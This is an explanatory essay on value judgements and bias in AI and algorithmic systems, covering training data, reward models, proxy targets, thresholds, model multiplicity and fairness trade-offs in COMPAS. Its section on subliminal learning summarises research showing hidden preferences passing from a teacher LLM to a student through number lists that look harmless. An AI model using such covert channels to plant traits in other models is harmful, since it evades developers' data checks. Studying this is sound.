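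Feng and colleagues chose partisan text deliberately, whereas Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined ordinary training data in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset gathered from the web, for long passages that matched news the Chinese state had scripted or curated, and found 3.1 million matching documents. That is only 1.64% of the total, but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would have left most of the material in the dataset.

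Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by giving an open model, Llama 2, extra pretraining on it. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, so the cause was not just Chinese news in general. Across 37 countries, commercial models also described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This result is only a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what those models trained on, but the Llama 2 experiment makes it considerably more credible that training data is the cause.

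### Raters and reward models

Post-training adds the judgements of whoever rates the model's answers. Raters often choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from these choices to score new answers as the raters would.

Training an LLM on raters' preferences can turn a modest majority among the raters into near-unanimity in the LLM. Suppose an LLM is equally likely to give a sympathetic or a stern answer about benefit cuts, and 60% of raters prefer the sympathetic one. The usual reward model scores the sympathetic answer higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The developer then trains the LLM to maximise its score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from its earlier behaviour. If the training fully succeeds, it multiplies the odds of the sympathetic answer by e^(0.41/β). With β at 1, the LLM gives the sympathetic answer 60% of the time, which matches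 the share of raters who prefer it. With β at 0.1, it does so 98% of the time. The developer's choice of β therefore affects how often the LLM gives the answer the minority prefers, even if the developer chose it for purely technical reasons.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements about the same topics. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The raters' politics seemed a likely cause, so Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of model and four datasets, including science questions and facts from Wikipedia, and removed the little political content they found. The left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of the 12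 combinations of model size and dataset.

The left-leaning statements on climate change may have scored higher partly because they were truer, but that is a poor explanation for labour unions, where the lean was especially strong. On taxation, the right-leaning statements scored higher. Fulay and colleagues also checked whether false statements shared phrasing with right-wing ones, and found little sign of it except in one dataset. They left the cause unexplained. Another LLM, GPT-3.5, had written the political statements, and it may have made one side sound more factual. The result shows that a developer can get a reward model with a political lean without asking anyone for an opinion.

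Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven models before and after post-training by asking each version which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft. Six of the seven were close to neutral before post-training. Afterwards, all three Western models had moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models had moved towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 shifted most, from neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

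Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China, though, and with seven companies the pattern could be chance (p = 0.125 on a simple count of directions). The study's title is a little misleading, since the examples and ratings used in post-training are data too. The study also doesn't rule out an influence from pretraining. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the earlier models may have had preferences that their questions didn't reveal, and in the experiment by Waight and colleagues the effect of the scripted news survived a round of post-training in English. Pretraining probably leaves a model able to express many outlooks, and post-training makes some of them much more likely to appear.

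### Do models share their makers' politics?

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 LLMs to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without asking for opinions. In a new conversation, they showed each LLM its own description and asked how positive the writer seemed to be about the person. American models writing in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more positively, while Chinese models writing in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders much more positively.

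This shows that the models differ, but not that they absorbed their creators' ideology. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes, because most companies disclose too little about how they build their models. The differences between American models also fit the paper's title less well than the differences between countries. As many people would have guessed, Google's model was the most favourable to progressive figures and xAI's was at the other end, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled xAI's.

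Other studies suggest that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models with survey answers from people in both countries. All twenty models answered more like Americans, and prompting them in Chinese made only a slight difference. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices on divisive United Nations resolutions differed widely from the United States' votes. A model's answers can apparently resemble Americans' on personal values and still conflict with American foreign policy.

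Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, separated the effect of a model's origin from that of the language it writes in. They took 60 political issues from American and Chinese news and asked two American and two Chinese models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about them. Each model received 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. Another LLM, which Lim and Röttger had checked against human judgements, classified the stance of each response.

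The prompt's language and the model's country of origin both affected the responses, and language mattered slightly more overall. In English, 34% of the responses about China from DeepSeek's model were mostly or entirely critical, compared with 33% from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. When the prompts were in Chinese, the share of favourable responses rose from 16% to 38% for DeepSeek and from 11% to 31% for GPT-4o-mini. The American model therefore gave a larger share of favourable responses about China in Chinese than the Chinese model did in English. Origin had more influence on issues about the United States, where the Chinese models were more critical. An office that serves the public in two languages should therefore test its LLM in both.

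Language does not always skew answers in this direction. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty to 17 models, and DeepSeek's model gave acceptable answers to five in Chinese but only one in English. The study interprets this as a sign of deliberate tuning for foreign readers, which is possible, but ten questions are too few to establish it.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

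Developers increasingly train LLMs on text that other LLMs wrote, and a skew can spread this way even if the text looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A researcher tells one LLM, the teacher, that it loves cats, and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. The researcher discards answers that contain anything other than numbers and trains a second LLM, the student, on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

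The effect can be very large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the original model chose "cat" in 3.1% of its answers. A student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher did so in 2.9%, and a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats did so in 91.1%. In Cloud and colleagues' explanation, the teacher and student start with the same internal weights. Giving the teacher a preference for cats changes its weights slightly, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. When the student is trained to imitate those numbers, its weights move in roughly the same direction as the teacher's, and it picks up the preference too.

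But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues failed to produce it in Llama 3.1. In Qwen, it depended on the size of the adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers often train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and it weakened if the system prompt changed after training. One student model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was removed. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect from a prompted teacher in just one of four models.

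Some of these limits may not apply generally. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model, so it is not just a by-product of adapters. They also found it between models with different starting weights, though much weaker. When teacher and student began as the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every comparison student that had learned from an unbiased teacher, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students did, typically by less than one point.

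Tang and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and colours, so their results do not show how easily a political leaning would spread this way. But they found that a student can inherit its teacher's preferences about a subject even when every mention of that subject has been removed from the training text. A vendor that trains its model on another model's output therefore needs to test the teacher as well as search the text.

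## Which value judgements do designers make when they choose what to predict and when to act?

Designers would have to make value judgements even if the training data were flawless. They have to choose what the model predicts, how high a score must be before the system acts, and what to do with cases that fit the general rule badly. Usually they also have to pick one model from many that perform equally well.

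### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide whom to invite. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used tool with the records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outsiders, they had the tool's inputs, its scores and its target variable. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

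Although the tool did not use race, black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia.

The cause was the target variable. The hospital wanted to know who would need care, but the vendor had trained the model to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. It did that well for both groups. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, jobs and childcare, and to distrust between black patients and doctors.

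A more accurate model of cost would not have helped. Suppose two patients have the same five illnesses, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other, who can't get time off work to see a specialist, will cost $8,200. A model that predicted both bills to the dollar would still rank the first patient higher. The skew comes from the gap between cost and need, which better predictions of cost would reproduce more accurately.

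To measure the harm, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a corrected list. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Among those whom the tool put forward automatically, the share of black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That simulation relied on knowing how sick each patient turned out to be, which no hospital knows in advance. A better guide to what a designer could achieve is a second experiment, in which the researchers trained three new models on the same data and changed only the target variable. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%:

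| Target variable | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of black patients but found fewer of the most expensive patients. Obermeyer and colleagues call the vendor's choice of cost reasonable, since saving money was one of the programme's aims. The table can inform the choice between the three targets, but that choice depends on what the extra nurses are meant to achieve.

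Human review corrected very little of this. 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were black. Picking patients at random within each score band would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

The vendor repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, its black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than its white patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a trial, and in 2019 the researchers and the vendor still only hoped to include the improvement in a later version. In 2020 Congress asked a federal health research agency to review algorithms that use race or ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023), although this tool used neither. *Detecting, Characterizing,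 and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) presents a way to catch the problem earlier by comparing possible target variables, which it tested on this same cost problem with only 1,024 patients. But *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) still described tools of this kind as often predicting future spending, so the remedy is probably not used as widely as it is known.

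### Where the threshold comes from

If a model's scores are probabilities, the right threshold follows from how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that flagging an honest claim does harm *a*, missing a fraudulent one does harm *b*, and correct decisions do no harm. For a claim with probability *p* of being fraudulent:

1. Acting is a mistake only if the claim is honest, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*a*.
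2. Not acting is a mistake only if the claim is fraudulent, so its expected harm is *pb*.
3. Acting is therefore better when (1 − *p*)*a* < *pb*, which rearranges to *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Choosing the option with the lowest expected cost is a standard principle. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version, in which correct decisions can also have costs.

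If a city thinks a missed fraud is four times as bad as a wrong flag (*a* = 1, *b* = 4), its threshold should be 0.2. If it thinks the reverse (*a* = 4, *b* = 1), the threshold should be 0.8. With the same model and evidence, a household with a 50% chance of being fraudulent gets a letter under the first policy but not under the second.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how bad each mistake is assumed to be relative to the other. Officials may not have realised that their threshold implies such a judgement. The invented city sends letters at a score of 25, so it treats missing a fraud as three times as bad as freezing an honest household's payments. Its neighbour, with a threshold of 50, treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

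Suppose that raising the threshold from 25 to 50 would reduce the number of honest households that get letters from 500 to 80, and the number of frauds caught from 300 to 120. The better threshold then depends entirely on the weights:

| Threshold | Honest households flagged | Frauds missed | Total harm if *a* = 1, *b* = 4 | Total harm if *a* = 4, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500 | 200 | 1,300 | 2,200 |
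| 50 | 80 | 380 | 1,600 | 700 |

Choosing whichever threshold makes the system more accurate is still a value judgement. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so this choice sets *a* equal to *b*. Here it would mean a threshold of 50, with 95.4% of decisions correct against 93.0%. Software can make this choice by default. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes a program that examines models and can find the best threshold automatically. If the user does not enter a cost ratio, the program assumes a ratio of 1.

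The city could measure how much money a typical fraud takes and how many wrongly frozen households fall behind on their rent. But, as the argument from inductive risk implies, data cannot determine how to weigh lost public money against missed rent. Because the treasury bears one loss and a family bears the other, that weighting is a political choice as well as a moral one, even when a programmer makes it.

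The harm from a mistake can also differ between households, and using one threshold for all of them assumes that it does not. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each record can have its own threshold when the harm varies. If freezing payments does three times as much harm to a family without savings, and *b* is still 4, the threshold for that family rises from 0.2 to 3/7 (about 0.43).

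The formula works only if the scores are true probabilities, and a model trained on investigators' verdicts, as the city's was, may not produce them. The formula also does not determine where an institution with a fixed number of places should stop. If a care-management programme takes patients from the top of the list until it is full, whoever set its budget has in effect set the threshold.

### The grades that England took back

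The British A-level grades of 2020, which Stinson uses as an example of an oppressive model, show how a rule can produce a skew even when the data are correct. In place of exams, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, asked schools to estimate the grade each candidate would have got in each subject and to rank the candidates. The Economics Observatory explains that one of the main aims was to avoid grade inflation, so the national results had to look much like those of earlier years.

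Pearson's *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020) summarises the method that Ofqual chose:

1. Take the grades that the school's candidates got in the subject from 2017 to 2019.
2. Adjust that distribution if this year's candidates had better or worse earlier results than their predecessors.
3. Hand out the resulting grades in order of the school's ranking.

At a hypothetical school, 20 candidates take history each year, and usually two get an A, six a B, eight a C and four a D. In 2020 the teachers think that their best candidate deserves an A* and the next four an A. If the 2020 group's earlier results are ordinary, the top two candidates get an A and the next three get a B. An unusually strong group could raise the whole distribution, but one exceptional pupil would hardly affect it.

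This method makes little sense for a school that enters three candidates a year, because three past results are almost no help in predicting the next three. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) therefore sets out a separate procedure for schools with a small entry in a subject. With about five candidates or fewer, the teachers' grades stood, and with up to about fifteen they counted in part. Teachers' grades were generally higher than the calculated ones, so candidates in very small classes gained. Because small classes are more common in private schools and in less popular subjects such as Latin, the exception favoured pupils who were already well off, even though it was statistically sensible.

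The clearest losers were strong candidates in large classes at schools with weak past results. It is less clear that poorer pupils as a group lost more than richer ones. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) compares teachers' grades with the calculated ones and finds adjustments of similar size across social groups. The gap between the two sets of grades was larger for better-off students at A and A*, and larger for poorer students at lower grades. These averages cannot show what happened to an exceptional pupil at a struggling school, which was the main complaint. But they mean that Stinson's charge of class bias needs evidence beyond the rule about past results.

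Schools also found it hard to work out what had happened to their pupils' grades. According to FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2020* (2020), Ofqual's 319-page technical report still left out some of the details, and the explanations sent to schools raised more questions than they answered. The calculated grades "did not command public confidence", according to Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020*. Within days they were dropped, and candidates received their teachers' grade wherever it was higher.

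The replacement also benefited some schools more than others. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that average grades rose most at schools with weaker past results, probably because the strongest schools had little room to rise. The original rule protected the value of grades from other years at the expense of individuals in 2020, and the replacement did the opposite. Even if every past grade in Ofqual's data was correct, someone still had to choose between the two rules.

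### Equally accurate models can treat groups differently

A designer who has settled the target and the threshold still has to choose a model. Imagine a bank with 100 male and 100 female applicants. In each group, 50 would repay a loan. The bank trains two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 65 | 51 |
| Women approved | 35 | 49 |
| Loans to people who will not repay | 15 | 15 |
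| Refusals of people who would have repaid | 15 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |

The two models make the same number of mistakes of each kind. Model A makes all its bad loans to men, and everyone it wrongly refuses is a woman, while Model B spreads both mistakes almost evenly. Researchers use the term model multiplicity when different models perform equally well. It happens partly because training nearly always involves chance, such as which records the program uses and in what order. The bank could run the same program twice and get Model A the first time and Model B the second. If it keeps the first model that is accurate enough, it is choosing more or less at random. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) warns that a model chosen at random may be much more discriminatory than the best available one.

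This idea appears in the US legal doctrine of disparate impact, which allows a claimant to challenge a policy that looks neutral but produces worse results for a protected group. The firm can reply that it needs the policy for a legitimate business purpose. The claimant can still win by showing that an alternative would serve that purpose with a smaller disparity.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that the firm itself should have to look for a less discriminatory model before it deploys one. According to the paper, a firm can hardly call its model necessary if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. Such an alternative almost always exists. Developers already compare many models for accuracy, so comparing their selection rates as well would take little extra work, whereas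 a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the money for a search. The paper also recommends trying changes other than random retraining. In one study of US tax audits, researchers reduced the disparity without new data by predicting how much money an audit would recover rather than whether there was fraud.

The lender Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for black applicants than for white ones. The monitor then tried every possible subset of the model's features, along with different training settings, and found several models with smaller disparities. Their performance fell within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own measure, so the monitor counted them as equally good. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach would reduce accuracy too much and declined to adopt it. The process ended in an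 impasse after most of two years. The two sides disagreed about how small a loss of accuracy can be treated as no loss. Statistics can describe the uncertainty, but they can't settle how much of it a lender should have to accept.

Critics of the duty object that the search for a less discriminatory model could go on forever, because the next model might always be a little better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stopping rule. A firm trains another model only while the expected reduction in disparity is worth more than the cost of training, and the method gives the firm a statistical bound that it can show to a court. On public credit and housing data, each new model after about the 60th brought an improvement of only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. The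 rule largely answers the objection, but like the fraud threshold it needs an exchange rate, because the firm still has to decide how much money a smaller disparity is worth.

Reducing disparity must reduce accuracy only when a model is already very accurate, as Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* Suppose two groups of 100 applicants contain 60 and 40 people who would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people, so the groups' approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. Refusing 20 good applicants from the first group closes the gap, and the bank still approves 80% of all good applicants and no bad ones. If the bank scores a model by the share of good applicants approved minus the share of bad ones approved, this rule scores 0.8. A model that approves 90% of good applicants and 10% of bad ones also scores 0.8, so this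 fairly accurate model has an equally good alternative with no gap. However, the proof assumes that the designer knows who will repay, and Laufer and colleagues caution that there may be no realistic model that achieves this.

Laufer and colleagues also found that a claimant could present in court a rule that approves everyone in the bank's old records who repaid, and the same fraction of each group among the newer applicants. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old records and show no disparity on the new ones, but it would be useless for future customers. They conclude that numbers alone cannot define a less discriminatory algorithm. A court also has to judge whether the alternative could reasonably be expected to work on people it has not been tried on.

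Some people will also lose out when a firm switches from Model A to Model B. Model A approves every man who would repay, while Model B refuses seven of them, who could fairly object that they did nothing wrong. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) argues that this kind of arbitrariness can burden minorities more heavily, because their chances may depend more on which model the developer chose. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites evidence that imposing fairness between groups can make decisions about individuals more arbitrary. This is a drawback, but it does not favour keeping Model A, which just as arbitrarily refuses 15 women who would have repaid.

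Black and colleagues also consider whether the duty amounts to affirmative action, which the Supreme Court has struck down in college admissions. They answer that comparing the effects of whole models does not mean deciding any individual's case by race.

For now, a US lender that stops searching once it finds an accurate model faces less risk of federal enforcement than it did in 2024. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had joined other federal agencies in ending enforcement of disparate-impact claims. In October, two organisations sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for removing or narrowing three long-standing protections against lending discrimination, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. That case is still pending.

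## Can a system satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once?

A system cannot satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once unless the groups it deals with have the same base rate or it never makes a mistake. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers studying educational and employment tests found that several definitions of fairness conflict (Smola and Smola, *The Pokémon Theorem*, 2026). The problem later became famous through an argument about COMPAS, the program that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending.

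### The argument over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked up which of them had a new arrest within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anyone with a 5 or more as flagged. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
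|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had failed to flag a much larger share of the white defendants.

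Northpointe, the vendor, analysed the same data and rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It pointed to the last row of the table, where a flag means nearly the same thing for both groups. The same was true of individual scores. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found that 61% of black defendants and 60% of white defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. Scores with this property are called calibrated. ProPublica replied that things look very different to the defendants whom COMPAS wrongly classified as future criminals.

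Both sides had their figures roughly right. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% and affected the last row of the table, but it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates.

### Why the numbers cannot all match

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were asking for things that COMPAS could not deliver together. Her proof uses four quantities, measured separately for each group:

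- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses.

The relationship between them follows from counting the people flagged:

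1. The correctly flagged people make up *p*(1 − FNR) of the group.
2. The wrongly flagged people make up (1 − *p*)FPR of the group.
3. By the definition of PPV, the number wrongly flagged is (1 − PPV)/PPV times the number correctly flagged.
4. So (1 − *p*)FPR = *p*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
5. Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

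If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

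The designer has to let the groups differ on at least one measure. The designer could lower Group A's false positive rate to 13% and keep PPV at 0.7, but the system would then miss 70% of Group A's reoffenders instead of 30%. Alternatively, the designer could allow more false positives in Group B until both groups had error rates of 30%, but a flag would then be right 70% of the time in Group A and only 50% of the time in Group B.

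In Broward County, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova calculates that equalising the false positive rates while holding positive predictive value (PPV) at its level for white defendants would mean missing about 70% of black reoffenders. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ between the groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. Their three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people who reoffend have the same average score across groups, and that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score across groups.

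If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, *p*. Suppose reoffenders have the same average score, *x*, in both groups, and everyone else has the same average score, *y*. Then *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* in each group. If the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, then 0.5 = 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* and 0.3 = 0.3*x* + 0.7*y*. The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, so the scores can be calibrated and have equal averages across groups only if the system predicts perfectly.

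Equal base rates are the other exception, because both equations are then the same. They make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk, one of which had more people at high risk. A single threshold still gave that group a higher false positive rate.

The theorem applies to any method of assigning risk scores, so judges who estimated each defendant's risk themselves would face the same conflict.

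### Choosing a metric is a moral choice

An auditor who tests a system for equal false positive rates sides with the people it wrongly flags, while one who tests for equal positive predictive value sides with the official who needs a flag to be equally likely to be correct for every group. A system usually can't pass both tests, so the choice of test can determine the verdict. Johnson therefore treats the debates about fairness in such tools as a new version of the argument from inductive risk.

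The choice of fairness definition should depend partly on what happens to flagged people. Suppose a flag adds a year to a sentence. With ProPublica's figures, black defendants who would not reoffend would then serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. This is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the extra year. If a flag brings help instead, the false negative rate matters more, because the people who lose out are those the system misses. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school that offers tutoring to pupils likely to fail.

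An auditor can put off the choice by reporting several metrics. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports several because a single metric can hide the trade-off. Somebody still has to decide which gap counts as a failure. Lawmakers who rely on the impact ratio have already chosen selection rates, and the EU standard that will define bias testing will involve a similar choice.

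### Are error rates the wrong thing to compare?

Some critics think ProPublica chose a bad metric. An example from Grant (2023), which *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) repeats, shows why. In the example, professional thieves have a 90% chance of reoffending and amateurs have a 10% chance. One group contains 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and the other contains 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. A judge detains every professional and releases every amateur, regardless of group.

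In the first group, 10 of the 19 people who would not have reoffended are professionals, so the false positive rate is 53%. In the second group, only one of the 91 people who would not have reoffended is a professional, so the rate is 1%. The judge applied the same rule to everyone, and the difference comes entirely from the mix of people in each group.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) adds that a group's false positive rate can improve while its situation gets worse. Suppose a court wrongly detains 100 of the 500 black defendants who would not reoffend, a rate of 20%. The police then start arresting more black residents for minor drug offences. This brings in 300 more defendants who would not reoffend, and the court releases them all as low risk. The false positive rate falls to 12.5%, although the court still wrongly detains the same 100 people and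 300 others now have an arrest record.

They would rather estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everybody. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effect of departing from this approach in Broward County. They built their own model of violent reoffending and assumed that 30% of defendants would be detained. A single threshold would have detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones, with false positive rates of 32% and 14%. Equalising those rates without detaining more people would have meant releasing some high-risk defendants and detaining low-risk ones instead, which would have increased violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%.

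It also meant using a different threshold for each race. In the 2018 paper's example, the best single threshold is a 25% risk, but equal false positive rates require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The paper gives the 17% threshold to black defendants, but its discussion makes sense only if that threshold applies to white defendants.) A white defendant with a 20% risk would be jailed, while a black defendant with a 30% risk would be released.

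The same problem arises with gender. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which also argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, notes that base rates differ far more between men and women than between races. Few people would want courts to jail more low-risk women just to raise their false positive rate to men's.

These arguments show that unequal false positive rates don't prove that a rule is unfair, but the inequality may still be harmful. In the first group of thieves, more than half of those who would have stopped committing crimes are in jail.

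Calibration, the test Northpointe prefers, doesn't prove that a system is fair either. Suppose 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend. A malicious official sorts the black defendants into groups with a 10%, 20% or 40% risk, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. All the scores are calibrated, yet jailing everyone who scores above 30% would jail some black defendants and no white ones.

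COMPAS was not even calibrated between the sexes. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Using a single threshold for all groups also has a weakness. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that detention might harm some groups more than others, in which case their own reasoning could justify different thresholds.

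### Is approximately fair good enough?

Bell and colleagues object that the rates rarely need to match exactly. They think a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. With a small tolerance, they find many possible models that roughly equalise PPV and both error rates, even when base rates differ moderately. Experiments on five real datasets support this. Having only a few places to fill can also make it easier for an institution to meet these criteria.

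The COMPAS figures illustrate what this could mean. Suppose a higher cutoff for black defendants reduced their false positive rate to 30% and raised their false negative rate to 40%. Their PPV would then be about 68%, by Chouldechova's identity. Compared with ProPublica's data, the gap between black and white defendants would shrink from 21 to 7 percentage points for false positives and from 20 to 8 for false negatives, but grow from 4 to 9 for PPV.

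Whether a nine-point gap is small is another value judgement. This solution also again requires a separate cutoff for each race, which US courts view with suspicion when a government does it. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conflict returns as the tolerance shrinks, unless the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. Still, the reply seems to me a good answer to anyone who treats the theorems as a reason to stop trying. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues that the theorems often overstate the trade-offs developers face in practice.

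### Where the base rates come from

All the COMPAS figures count arrests, not offences. Chouldechova points out that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some defendants who look like false positives probably did reoffend. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the comparison between groups may be misleading.

Equal scores may not mean equal risk when a score predicts arrests rather than reoffending. Suppose the police catch 80% of reoffenders in one group and 50% in another. If a score correctly gives people in both groups a 40% chance of arrest, their chance of reoffending is 50% in the first group and 80% in the second. The score is perfectly calibrated for arrests but badly skewed against the first group, which the police watch more closely.

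Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this is a serious problem, especially for minor drug offences, and say it has no easy solution. One partial remedy is to predict arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe depend less on how the police treat each group. Even on this measure, the groups differed in Broward County, where 21% of black defendants were arrested for a new violent offence, compared with 12% of white defendants.

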